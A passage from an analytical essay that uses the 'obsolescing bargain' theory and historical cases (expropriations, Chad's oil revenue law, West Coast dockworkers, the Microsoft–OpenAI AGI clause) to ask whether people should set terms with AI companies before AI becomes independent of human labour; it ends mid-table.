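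Suppose, in the invented example, that θ stays at 0.2 until an AI company completes a fully automated supply chain, and then jumps to 0.9. If people can see this coming, they should keep learning and sign just before it happens. In year 2, for instance, they could get 40 × 0.8 = 32. If they can't see it coming, waiting is a gamble. Let h be the chance that the jump happens during the first year. People who wait until year 1 then get 40 × 0.7 = 28 if it hasn't happened and 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 if it has, so on average they can expect

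28(1 − h) + 3.5h = 28 − 24.5h

This is more than the 20 they could have immediately only if h is below about one third.

The reply is more convincing for hold-up than for the obsolescing bargain. A company knows when it has paid for a factory, but a host country gradually learns to run a mine, and the company may not notice when it has become replaceable. AI systems could likewise take over parts of their own supply chain one at a time. Each step might look too small to justify a negotiation, and people who waited for an obvious deadline could act too late.

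People could also delay the step itself, which would give them time to learn while they still had leverage. MacAskill suggests several ways to slow a very rapid period of AI progress, including mandatory safety tests for AI systems used in AI research and international limits on new chips or power stations. He sees two serious obstacles, which are the fear that rivals would carry on and the difficulty of enforcing laws against progress that came from software alone. He is somewhat more hopeful about the politics, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten the leaders of both the United States and China.

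## Does leverage fall once an investment is sunk? The record

A deadline set by the next irreversible step matters only if investors usually lose leverage by taking such steps. Vernon's theory predicts that they do, and researchers have tested it on decades of dealings between foreign companies and host governments.

### The rise and fall of expropriation

The prediction looked right until about 1975. Andersson (1989), in *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries*, studied takeovers of foreign companies in developing countries from 1960 to 1985, using data collected by Kobrin and Michael Minor. An "act" covers all the firms a government took over in one industry in one year, so the count measures how often governments seized property, not the property's value. The number of acts peaked at 83 in 1975, averaged 16 a year from 1977 to 1979 and dropped to 2.5 a year in the early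 1980s. The nine years from 1968 to 1976 account for 72.1% of all acts, at a yearly rate almost five times that of the other 17 years.

Governments' choice of targets fits Vernon's mechanism. Andersson cites Kobrin's earlier finding that companies were most at risk of takeover if their technology was mature and easy to copy and they had developed local managers. Governments took over a larger share of firms in mining, oil, infrastructure and banking than in manufacturing.

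The end of the wave of takeovers fits the model much less well. Host countries presumably had more engineers and managers in 1980 than in 1970, so their independence (θ) should have kept rising, and many observers expected more takeovers. Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992 and found that the decline in takeovers had continued.

Andersson considers several explanations for the decline in takeovers. A shortage of good targets seems unlikely, because takeovers fell in nearly every sector, including those where plenty of foreign firms remained. A drop in new investment also seems unlikely, because investment didn't fall until after takeovers had peaked. Kobrin suggested that governments had found other ways to get what they wanted, such as taxes and regulation. Andersson doubts this, citing data on American manufacturing subsidiaries in developing countries. Between 1977 and 1982, the proportion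 that had to meet performance requirements, such as a minimum level of exports, fell from 11% to 9%, while the proportion that received investment incentives rose from 11.9% to 15%.

Andersson's tax figures support Kobrin more than Andersson acknowledges. Foreign income taxes took 42% of these subsidiaries' pre-tax income in 1977 and 53% in 1982. Andersson discounts the increase because the revenue hardly grew after inflation. But a larger share of a smaller profit could mean either that governments had become stronger bargainers or that taxes simply fell more slowly than profits. In Asia the governments' share went down, so the figures don't settle the matter.

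Andersson's own explanation is competition between host countries. Suppose a country could gain 30 by seizing foreign companies. If its neighbours leave such companies alone, a seizure costs it 40 in future investment, because investors can easily go to the neighbours instead. If its neighbours are seizing companies too, investors are already wary of the whole region, and a seizure costs it only 20. The country loses 10 by seizing companies alone but gains 10 when its neighbours do too, so widespread seizure and widespread restraint can both persist.

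Andersson thinks cheap bank loans moved countries from the first pattern to the second. From 1974, banks had large deposits from oil exporters and lent them to developing countries with good reputations. Some governments stopped seizing companies so that they could borrow, which left those still seizing them more exposed. He tested this on 35 countries and found that those with more foreign investment to lose stopped seizures sooner. His estimates imply that a country with twice as much investment stopped in about a fifth less time. The effect is statistically significant only after he drops three other variables, so this is weak evidence.

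If Andersson is right, a good reputation is valuable mainly while most others have one. An AI company that broke its promises to workers or towns would lose those workers or towns to its rivals, but if every company broke its promises at about the same time, none would lose much. People who rely on reputation to protect the terms of their deals could therefore lose that protection suddenly, even if θ rose slowly.

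### Oil prices and weak institutions

Oil provides a cleaner test because its price is public. In a study they summarised on VoxEU, Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin examined 73 nationalisations of foreign oil producers from 1960 to 2002. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high compared with its long-run trend and when leaders faced few checks on their power. Most of the nationalisations were in the 1970s. They almost disappeared when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and returned when prices rose again. In 2007, for example, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned projects worth billions of dollars in Venezuela.

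The result on institutions also holds within countries. The same country was more likely to nationalise when its institutions were weaker, so the finding doesn't just reflect lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Libya.

A high price can end a bargain even if the host has learned nothing. Suppose the host could produce 60% of a mine's output alone (θ = 0.6), a seizure would cost it the equivalent of 20 a year in penalties, and the agreed tax is half of output. If the mine yields y a year, the host keeps the agreement only if

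0.5y ≥ 0.6y − 20

which holds while y is at most 200. At y = 100, the tax brings in 50 and seizure would bring in 40. If the price triples, the tax brings in 150 and seizure would bring in 160, so the host takes the mine, although θ and the penalty are the same as before.

A tax rate that rose with the price could prevent this, and both sides would be better off if the more efficient company stayed. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin explain that someone would have to enforce such a contract, and here the government is both a party and the enforcer. The company has to rely on the government's interest in future revenue, which may seem small compared with an immediate windfall.

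Two recent disputes fit this pattern. Mali's military government adopted a mining code in 2023 that gave the state a claim to larger stakes in mines, and pressed the Canadian company Barrick to accept it at Loulo-Gounkoto, the country's largest gold mine. The authorities detained employees, blocked exports and seized about three tonnes of gold. In June 2025, as gold prices were reaching record highs, a court put the mine under a temporary administrator. The two sides settled in November 2025 and Barrick got the mine back, which may mean Mali still needed the company to run it well. Niger's military government went further, nationalising Somaïr, a mine majority-owned by the French uranium company Orano, in June 2025.

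These cases suggest watching the value of what AI produces as well as its independence of people. An AI company that kept its promises while profits were modest might break them after a breakthrough, even if it still needed people as much as before.

### Factories that stayed useful

Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and found that manufacturing is the main exception to Vernon's prediction. Power could shift to the host country where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to the company's other plants. But the company lost bargaining power very slowly, and could even gain it, where technology kept changing or production was spread across many countries.

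Links to other plants protect a company from seizure. A factory that makes one part for a worldwide production network may be worth little to a government that seizes it, because the other parts, and often the customers, are elsewhere.

The study has some weaknesses. Brazil and Mexico supply a third of the subsidiaries, although Kobrin found much the same results after allowing for this. Researchers in this field usually measure bargaining success by how much of a subsidiary the foreign parent owns, which is easy to observe. But a government that can't get shares may still get a great deal through taxes or rules on local suppliers.

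### Power plants and the meaning of renegotiation

Vernon's obsolescing bargain should apply clearly to private power plants, which are expensive and impossible to move, and mostly sell their electricity to a single state utility. Investors closed deals worth almost $14 billion in developing countries in 1998 but only $3 billion in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Woodhouse (2005), in *The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries*, found that governments and investors had renegotiated nearly everywhere. In the Philippines, they reopened 29 of 35 contracts.

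Many of the investors didn't mind these changes, so the support for the theory is weaker than it sounds. The Philippine contracts required the utility to pay for electricity whether or not it needed any, and after the crisis it sometimes paid plants that produced none. Investors accepted changes to the contracts and continued to rate the country favourably. In Thailand, the renegotiation helped investors because the government agreed to bear some of the losses from a falling currency, which the original contracts had left to the companies.

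A follow-up paper, *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes* (Woodhouse 2006), rates how individual projects turned out. Of the 34 entries in its table, 22 were positive for investors and the rest were mixed or negative. Woodhouse chose the cases to cover a range of circumstances and left out Pakistan and Indonesia, which had some of the best-known failures, so the proportion of good outcomes among all private power plants could be lower.

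Some investors did well because they had protected themselves in advance. The Trakya plant in Turkey cost more than twice as much per megawatt as three later Turkish plants, partly because investors considered the legal situation very risky. It ran for almost four years before the government tried to change the terms. Even if the government had succeeded, the owners might already have earned enough. Mining companies use the same strategy when they demand generous terms in the early years.

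Poland shows how much timing can matter. A gas plant that opened there in 2000 received several years of steady payments. A coal plant with a similar contract opened in January 2004, the same week the authorities announced they would cancel such contracts. Its main owner reportedly demanded $370 million to $420 million for the plant, which had cost $324 million. Poland decided to cancel the contracts because they conflicted with its plans for a competitive electricity market, which European Union law required, and not because it had learned to do without the investors.

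Renegotiation can also favour the company. GI Hub, an organisation that studies infrastructure, found 48 renegotiations in 146 public–private projects. The prices that projects could charge rose in 13 cases and fell in 10. Some companies probably bid low to win a contract, then asked for more once the government was locked in.

*Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that investment treaties now make it hard for governments to reopen a bad deal if the investor objects. Governments therefore need to get the first contract right and include rules for future events, such as a rise in prices. Mali and Niger show that treaties and arbitration don't always stop a determined government, but they can raise the cost of a seizure, especially for a country that wants to attract other investors.

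Sunk investment seems to make renegotiation likely, but heavy losses for the investor are much less common. Sunk investment alone is usually not enough to destroy an investor's position. The worst losses tended to occur where the host could run the asset reasonably well and had little to fear from courts or future investors, often after the asset had become much more valuable.

### States and employers that need fewer people

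Kobrin's manufacturers kept their leverage because they kept bringing new technology. But between people and AI, it is AI that is improving quickly. Human skills change slowly, and AI systems can learn many of them from recordings and written work. People therefore resemble the companies that governments were most likely to take over, those with mature technology that was easy to copy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that incentive weakens. Losing influence over one institution can also reduce people's influence over others. For instance, a company that no longer needs many workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that gets its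 revenue from such companies has less reason to refuse.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to affect states and companies in a similar way to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing their work. Their account starts with large office-based firms. Suppose a firm can get the work of a junior employee from an AI system for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than it pays a person. Most firms will at first hire fewer junior staff rather than fire the ones they have, and as AI improves they will stop hiring for the next level up too. Layoffs may come later, perhaps during a recession, when managers need to cut costs.

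If this sequence is right, there is no single moment when an investment is sunk and leverage disappears. The first to lose out are people the company never hires. They have no contract to defend and can't go on strike, and existing employees may not notice that their own position has weakened. A union that waited for layoffs before negotiating would probably have lost some of its leverage already.

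Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, high costs or cautious managers could slow all this down. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still has a generous welfare state, so income that doesn't depend on citizens' work need not lead a government to neglect them. The oil study also found that governments with more checks on their power seized less. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. It is uncertain whether institutions would stay strong if most citizens gradually lost their economic importance. Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions before that happens.

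### How far AI still depends on people

The newest figures show AI becoming more useful quite quickly, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can do without people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

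Labour's share of American income has fallen too. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). The share for the whole year could be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. A rising θ would lower labour's share, but so could profits rising for other reasons, such as weak competition between companies.

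Evidence on young workers is closer to what Drago and Laine predict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so some of the decline may have other causes.

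Physical work is probably where AI depends on people most. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a trial, but the robot still failed about once in 25 attempts, and packing parts is much easier than repairing a chip-making machine or a damaged power line. As with Bolivia's tin, the overall θ depends on the stage that is hardest to replace, which for AI may be chips or electricity.

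The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argued in *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026) that workers were unusually strong at the time. Only one in six British firms was taking up AI, although the government wanted Britain to adopt it faster than any other G7 country. Many employees used AI secretly because they feared their managers would give them more work. To find out where AI is useful, companies need staff who know how the work is really done. Ford, for example, rehired experienced engineers after its AI systems failed, and an executive admitted that the company had paid too little attention to what those engineers knew.

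The other source of leverage is political. According to the TUC, seven in ten people in Britain worry about the economic effects of AI, and 65% think large firms and investors will get most of the gains. Governments and AI companies want to avoid a backlash, so they have a reason to offer workers something. The TUC wants collective bargaining in the most exposed sectors and a legal right for workers to shape how employers use high-impact AI.

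The TUC has an interest in telling workers that they are strong, but its argument fits the theory in an important way. If firms can't use AI well without their employees' knowledge, then θ is low for now, and the employees can ask for a lot. But sharing that knowledge helps raise θ, so they should agree on pay, hours or job security before they help redesign the work. The TUC's point about Nordic countries suggests that employers could benefit too. Workers there have more power over new technology, and AI adoption is among the highest in the world, possibly because people resist it less when they expect to share the gains.

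### Data centres as the sunk asset

With data centres, the AI companies are the investors, and the government is the host whose position could improve.

How much a government could take from a data centre depends on what the company would earn elsewhere. Suppose the data centre earns $3 billion a year after running costs, and its chips would earn $2 billion in another country after the cost of moving them. The government could then take up to $1 billion a year before the company preferred to move the chips. If chips were so scarce that they would earn $2.7 billion elsewhere, the limit would fall to $0.3 billion. The owner of a data centre is therefore less vulnerable than the owner of a copper mine, because much of a data centre's value is in equipment that can be moved.

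Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the company regularly has to decide whether to buy new ones for the same site. A government that took the full $1 billion might get no further investment. It would probably gain even less by seizing the building, because it would have aging chips without the company's newest models or the engineers who improve them. In Kobrin's terms, this business has fast-changing technology and close links to operations elsewhere, and businesses of that kind have usually kept their leverage.

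Governments have nevertheless begun to ask more of data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator required large new data centres served by the power company AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less. This puts the risk of low demand on the data centre companies, whereas the Philippine government had carried that kind of risk for private power plants. Minnesota ended a sales tax exemption on data centres' electricity in 2025 but extended the exemption on their equipment to 35 years.

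Both cases are closer to early bargaining than to an obsolescing bargain, in which the host waits until the investor is trapped. Ohio set its terms for data centres that had not yet been built, when the companies still needed a grid connection. Minnesota took something away and gave something back, as one would expect from a state that wanted more investment.

Andersson's theory helps explain why states have been cautious. A state that raises its charges alone may lose the next data centre to its neighbour. If many states raised them together, companies would have fewer places to go. The TUC describes a backlash in both American parties against rapid data centre construction, which could lead states to act at about the same time. A sudden shift to tougher terms therefore seems possible, like the rather sudden end of takeovers in the late 1970s. The public would gain from tougher terms only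 if the government still answered to it.

### Measuring what AI could do without people

A direct measure of θ would do more to settle this dispute than any current indicator. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research show how much output would fall without AI, whereas θ depends on how much would remain without people. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, and 50 if its researchers work without AI. Without researchers, the AI systems might make no progress, or they might make 90 units. The speed-up from AI is twofold in both cases, but θ is 0 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

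A developer could estimate θ by giving AI systems a set of research projects with no human help and comparing the results with those of similar projects that people had worked on. The test would have to run long enough for problems to arise, because an AI system might manage a month of research but fail when it needed a new approach, just as a mine can run for a few days without its engineers until something breaks. For the physical supply chain, one could measure how long a data centre would keep running without repairs or deliveries, and how many of the jobs in that chain robots can already do.

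Strikes are a natural experiment on the same question. If harmful videos stayed online longer while TikTok's Berlin moderators were on strike, the company still needed the moderators; if they did not, it probably could do without them, at least for short periods.

Researchers would also need to record the terms people receive, since Hanson and others expect law to protect people even at a high θ. They could compare pay, severance and job security in occupations where AI's independence has risen quickly with similar occupations where it has not. If terms got worse only in the first group, that would support settling early. If terms did not get worse there, especially where workers had strong legal rights, that would strengthen the case for relying on institutions.

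The companies that could provide the best data have reasons to withhold it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An AI company may also prefer that its employees not know how easily it could replace them. Governments that are still negotiating over permits and electricity could make regular tests of this kind a condition.

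## Do terms agreed at the height of leverage last?

A government can demand regular tests before it approves a data centre, but it also needs the company to keep running those tests ten years later, when the building is finished and the town depends on the company's taxes. People who favour setting terms early think a good agreement can survive this loss of leverage, while people who would rather keep control doubt it. Three agreements offer some evidence: the World Bank's deal with Chad over oil money, a 1960 contract for dockworkers on the American West Coast, and the terms that OpenAI accepted in 2019. In each case, one side set terms when the other badly needed it.

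### The World Bank and Chad's oil money

The American company Conoco found oil in southern Chad in 1973, but it stayed in the ground for three decades. Chad had gone through long civil wars, and because it has no coast, producers needed a pipeline through Cameroon to the Atlantic. In *Project Financing & Political Risk Mitigation*, Arbogast (2009), a former Exxon finance executive, explains that Exxon and its partners feared that either government could demand new terms once they had paid for the wells and the pipeline, as Vernon had described. Arbogast writes that the companies therefore wanted a lender that neither government would risk offending, and chose the World Bank.

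The oil companies and commercial banks would invest only if a partner such as the World Bank took part, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). The Bank and its private-sector arm provided only about 5% of the $6.5 billion the project had cost by 2008, but this condition gave them far more leverage than their share of the funding would suggest.

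The Bank used that leverage to influence how Chad spent its oil income. According to the World Bank's *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project*, Chad's parliament passed a law governing this spending on 30 December 1998, about 18 months before the Bank's board approved the loans. Out of every $100 in royalties, Chad had to put $10 into a fund for future generations and spend $72 on priority sectors such as health, education and roads, and $4.50 in the region that produced the oil. The government could use the remaining $13.50 as it liked. The companies paid the money into an account in London, and a committee that included four members from outside government had to endorse the spending.

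Chad's position had started to improve by the time the oil began to flow in 2003. The planners had assumed prices of $14 to $15 a barrel for 2004 to 2007, but American crude averaged about $38 in 2004 and $50 in 2005. They had expected Chad to earn $1.8 billion over the project's life, and it earned about that much in 2008 alone. The government also wanted weapons, because the war in neighbouring Darfur was spilling over the border and rebels were threatening the capital.

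In 2005 Chad asked the Bank to loosen the law. The Bank refused, and on 29 December Chad changed it anyway. The new version abolished the fund for future generations, raised the share the government could spend freely to 30%, and added security to the priority sectors. The government used the $36 million already in the fund to cover its deficit.

A week later the Bank froze the London account and suspended payments of about $124 million, a figure given in the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). Chad threatened to stop producing oil. In July 2006 the two sides agreed that Chad would spend 70% of its entire budget on priority sectors, which no longer included security, and the Bank accepted the end of the fund. GlobalCapital's *no oil on troubled waters* reported campaigners' complaints that this did not undo the damage.

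The new promise covered more money than the old one, but Chad spent only about 58% of its 2007 budget on the priority sectors. Arbogast points out that the Bank had given up its best means of enforcement, because most of the oil money now passed automatically from London to Chad. When rebels reached the capital in February 2008, President Idriss Déby declared a state of emergency and took the power to approve the budget by decree. The Bank suspended its lending again but could no longer freeze the account. That September, at the Bank's request, Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed on its oil programme loans, and the Bank withdrew from the country's oil sector.

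The penalty the Bank could threaten had hardly changed, but Chad had become much richer. The suspended $124 million was more than the Chadian government's total revenue in 2000, about $112 million. By 2008, when revenue exceeded $2 billion, the same sum was about 6% of it, and the final repayment was less than two weeks' revenue. A host state keeps an agreement only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and Chad now stood to gain many times more for about the same penalty.

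The two accounts disagree about whether better terms could have lasted. The Independent Evaluation Group mainly blames the government's lack of commitment and concludes that no other design would have reached the programme's goals without that commitment. Arbogast thinks the plan should have provided for high prices. He suggests dividing any windfall into money the government can spend at once, savings, and money for later projects. If the three parts had been equal and revenue had risen in line with prices, the government could have spent about 28% of its royalties freely in 2005, close to the 30% it took by changing the law. This would not have satisfied a government determined to buy more weapons, but it would have removed one reason to break the agreement.

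The evaluators think Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the deal, and that the project protected the environment and local people better. But the programme failed in its main aim of reducing poverty and improving government, and by most measures the country's governance got worse.

The evaluators also think that, given how far oil prices rose, the companies would almost certainly have built the pipeline without the Bank, perhaps a year or two later. Arbogast calls the Bank indispensable. Both could be right, because a project that looked too risky with oil at $15 a barrel would have looked much less risky at $50. The Bank was probably at the height of its leverage when it signed, and it got good terms on paper, but it had no penalty that grew with the oil revenue.

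### What protects a company's contract with a state

The oil companies' own terms lasted much better. Arbogast reports that by 2009 the companies had suffered no major contract revision, tax change or seizure, although Déby had pressed them for new terms. He gives much of the credit to the spending law, which held back money that already belonged to Chad, so the government quarrelled with the Bank before it confronted the companies. The Bank fought hard because it hoped to use the same model elsewhere.

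An earlier outside enforcer had protected Exxon less well. In 1978 Exxon financed oil fields in Malaysia with loans from banks that the Malaysian government also relied on, hoping this would deter a tax increase. Oil prices then soared, and Malaysia demanded higher taxes. The bankers made sure the project could still repay its loans after the increase, then stopped objecting, and Exxon paid. At best, the banks had limited the increase.

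Companies can also ask for a *stabilisation clause*, which either exempts a project from later changes in the law or requires the government to compensate the company for them. Under the second kind, a government that raises a yearly tax from 50 to 60 owes the company 10 a year. The company can usually take its claim to an international tribunal instead of the host country's courts.

Tribunals mostly award money and rarely restore the contract. In 2019, for example, one awarded ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion for the projects it had lost in Venezuela, but the company was still trying to collect years later. If a company has an even chance of collecting an award of 200, that award deters a government about as much as a guaranteed penalty of 100.

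Arbitration would probably bind an AI company better than it binds a government, because courts can seize the company's bank accounts and data centres.

### Dockworkers who sold their work rules

Dockworkers on the American West Coast could stop much of the region's trade by refusing to work. *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves* (IBEW 1245, 2017), a history published by an electricians' union, describes how, after a long strike in 1934, they stopped work hundreds of times to win rules on crew sizes and load weights. Their union, later known as the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), also controlled the halls that sent men to each job.

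By the 1950s machines were threatening the work that these rules protected. Unloading 10,000 tons of sugar had taken 6,650 hours of labour when it came in sacks, but took only 1,000 when it came in bulk. Harry Bridges, the union's leader, did not believe employers would keep paying for muscle when machines were so much stronger. In 1957 he asked delegates whether they wanted to continue their "guerrilla resistance" or give up some rules in return for specific benefits.

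Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the dockworkers' union agreed to let employers bring in machines, use smaller crews and stop paying dockworkers to handle the same cargo twice. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. The money paid for early retirement and for a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the men's hours. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered workers because of higher productivity, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977).

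The union gave up most of its rules permanently, but the agreement ran only until July 1966. The income guarantee did not cover income lost to a fall in trade, and if claims exceeded the employers' fixed payments, every worker's benefits would shrink in proportion. A strike that broke the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual $5 million. Men who were not yet fully registered got nothing from the fund.

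Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still held $13 million in 1966. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* says that the union paid a $1,200 bonus to each of 10,000 full-time dockworkers and then accepted a new agreement without the income guarantee. The union therefore gave up this protection after several good years, shortly before needing it.

Shipping containers then transformed the work. Imbagliazzo (2001), in *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!*, remembers that a crane could move in one lift what a crew of up to 20 had needed five hours to load. Total hours worked on the coast fell from 26.7 million in 1966 to 19.7 million in 1970. The promise of no layoffs didn't guarantee a full week's work. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* reports that employers hired skilled machine operators permanently, while most of the men who still went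 through the hiring halls worked only three days a week.

Imbagliazzo, who took part in the West Coast strike as a young dockworker, writes that New York's dockworkers' union kept its crew sizes and by 1969 had also won a guarantee of 2,080 paid hours a year, or 40 a week. If he is right, the union that kept control got a better guarantee than the West Coast union, which had sold its work rules. One participant's memory of how two coasts compared is only modest evidence, but it favours keeping control over selling it early.

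### The strike that restored the guarantee

In June 1971 the West Coast dockworkers voted by 9,317 to 343 to strike. They closed the ports for a total of 134 days, with a break in the autumn when President Nixon's government obtained a court order sending them back to work for 80 days. The employers had by then agreed to guarantee 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered workers and 18 to less senior ones (Pacific Maritime Association, 2025). The two sides were still arguing over who would pay if the guarantee proved expensive, and who had the right to pack and unpack containers.

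The settlement of February 1972 capped the employers' liability for the guarantee at $5.2 million a year. At $5 an hour, this would pay each of about 15,000 workers for roughly 70 hours, so the guarantee was safe only if work did not fall very far short. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) reports that a federal pay board next cut the first year's wage rise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and that federal judges then struck down a tax on containers packed by other workers and rules that reserved much of this packing for the union.

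The dockworkers recovered the lost 30 cents in 1974. Wage controls expired on 30 April, the men stopped work for one day on 1 May, and the employers agreed to restore the money within a week. The dockworkers did not recover the work of packing containers, which other workers could do in warehouses away from the docks.

This difference fits the earlier result that a group's leverage depends on controlling a chokepoint. Workers can pack a container almost anywhere, but somebody has to lift it on or off the ship at the quay. Containers reduced the number of people needed there and increased the damage each could do by stopping work. The registered workforce fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, mostly without layoffs because employers and the union restricted hiring. Even with fewer members, the union could still close the ports.

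The income guarantee that the strike won has lasted more than fifty years, although its details have changed. It still has its own section in the ILWU's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* for 2022 to 2028. In 2008 the union allowed employers to build automated terminals in return for further benefits, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. A later fact sheet with the same title (2025) adds that the union has the right to maintain and repair all present and future cargo equipment. That gives its members a role in keeping the machines running, as well as a payment for the jobs they lose.

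The union's solidarity has helped too. The container historian Marc Levinson notes that when office clerks struck in 2012, thousands of dockworkers refused to cross the picket lines. Without such support, employers might have automated the clerks' work, much as TikTok replaced its moderators in Berlin.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director during the 1960 talks, later judged that the workers had suffered only a temporary setback. Air Freight News quotes his view that unexpected developments did more to cause it than the plan's original design. His judgment seems fair for workers who stayed registered, but less so for people who were never hired on the docks. Even for the registered workers, the 1960 agreement doesn't show that early terms last by themselves. The income guarantee disappeared after six years, and the workers won it back because they could still stop the ships.

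### Microsoft's rights if OpenAI reached general intelligence

The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI are closer to an ordinary business contract. In 2019 OpenAI needed money and computing power, and Microsoft wanted technology to sell. OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling what it called "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end just as OpenAI's technology became most valuable.

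In Vernon's terms, Microsoft was the foreign company and OpenAI the host, and the contract said that Microsoft would lose its rights when OpenAI reached AGI. This could have prevented a dispute, but the two companies needed some way to tell when that had happened. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter left much open, including which work counts and how reliably a system must do it. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft in denying it.

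The programmer Willison (2026) collected the later versions of the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This financial test helped Microsoft, since OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by announcing a scientific breakthrough. A court can also check profits more easily than intelligence, although "able to generate" leaves room for argument.

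By October 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company and wanted Microsoft's support. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, and came out of the restructuring with about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies.

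The panel never had to decide anything. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed, but on 27 April they announced terms that no longer depended on either. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, however far its technology advances. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon reportedly prompted the talks.

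| Date | New term | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Licence for technology short of AGI | Funding, without selling rights to AGI | First place in selling OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 (reported) | AGI means systems able to earn about $100 billion | A clearer test, but a harder one to pass | Protection from an early announcement |
| October 2025 | Experts must confirm AGI | Support for its restructuring and freedom to buy computing elsewhere | Rights beyond AGI, and large cloud orders |
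| April 2026 | AGI no longer affects payments or rights | Sales through any cloud, and a limit on its payments | Payments that AGI cannot end early, and no more payments to OpenAI |

Both companies could benefit from removing a trigger that was hard to define. Suppose Microsoft's rights were worth 100, OpenAI had an even chance of ending them by declaring AGI, and the resulting dispute would cost each side 20. The clause would then cost Microsoft

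½ × (100 + 20) = 60

on average, but it would be worth only

½ × (100 − 20) = 40

to OpenAI. Microsoft could offer any concession worth between 40 and 60 for removing the clause, and both would be better off.

The last two changes therefore look more like mutual renegotiation than OpenAI forcing terms on Microsoft, since Microsoft had its contract and OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation each time. The changes still partly fit the obsolescing bargain. OpenAI had found other suppliers of money and computing power, and Microsoft lost first its right of first refusal and then its exclusive licence.

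Owning shares in OpenAI also meant that Microsoft lost less by compromising. If selling through Amazon raised OpenAI's value by $100, Microsoft's 27% stake would gain $27, so Microsoft could lose up to $27 in its own cloud business without being worse off. Most people who supply AI companies with labour or data own no shares in them.

### The cap on OpenAI's profits

The other early promise was meant to benefit people outside the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in March 2019 set up a business that could raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and promised everything above the investors' caps to the nonprofit, which controlled the business.

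The cap resembled the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the same year, and it raised the same worry that a company might try to escape its promise once the profits looked likely.

By 2025 OpenAI needed far more money than in 2019, and new investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, for instance, could cut its planned investment of up to $40 billion by about half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In October OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion. It would also receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

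Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps would have let investors take the first $100 billion and that the Foundation's stake stays at 26%. The results for different amounts paid out to all owners are:

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
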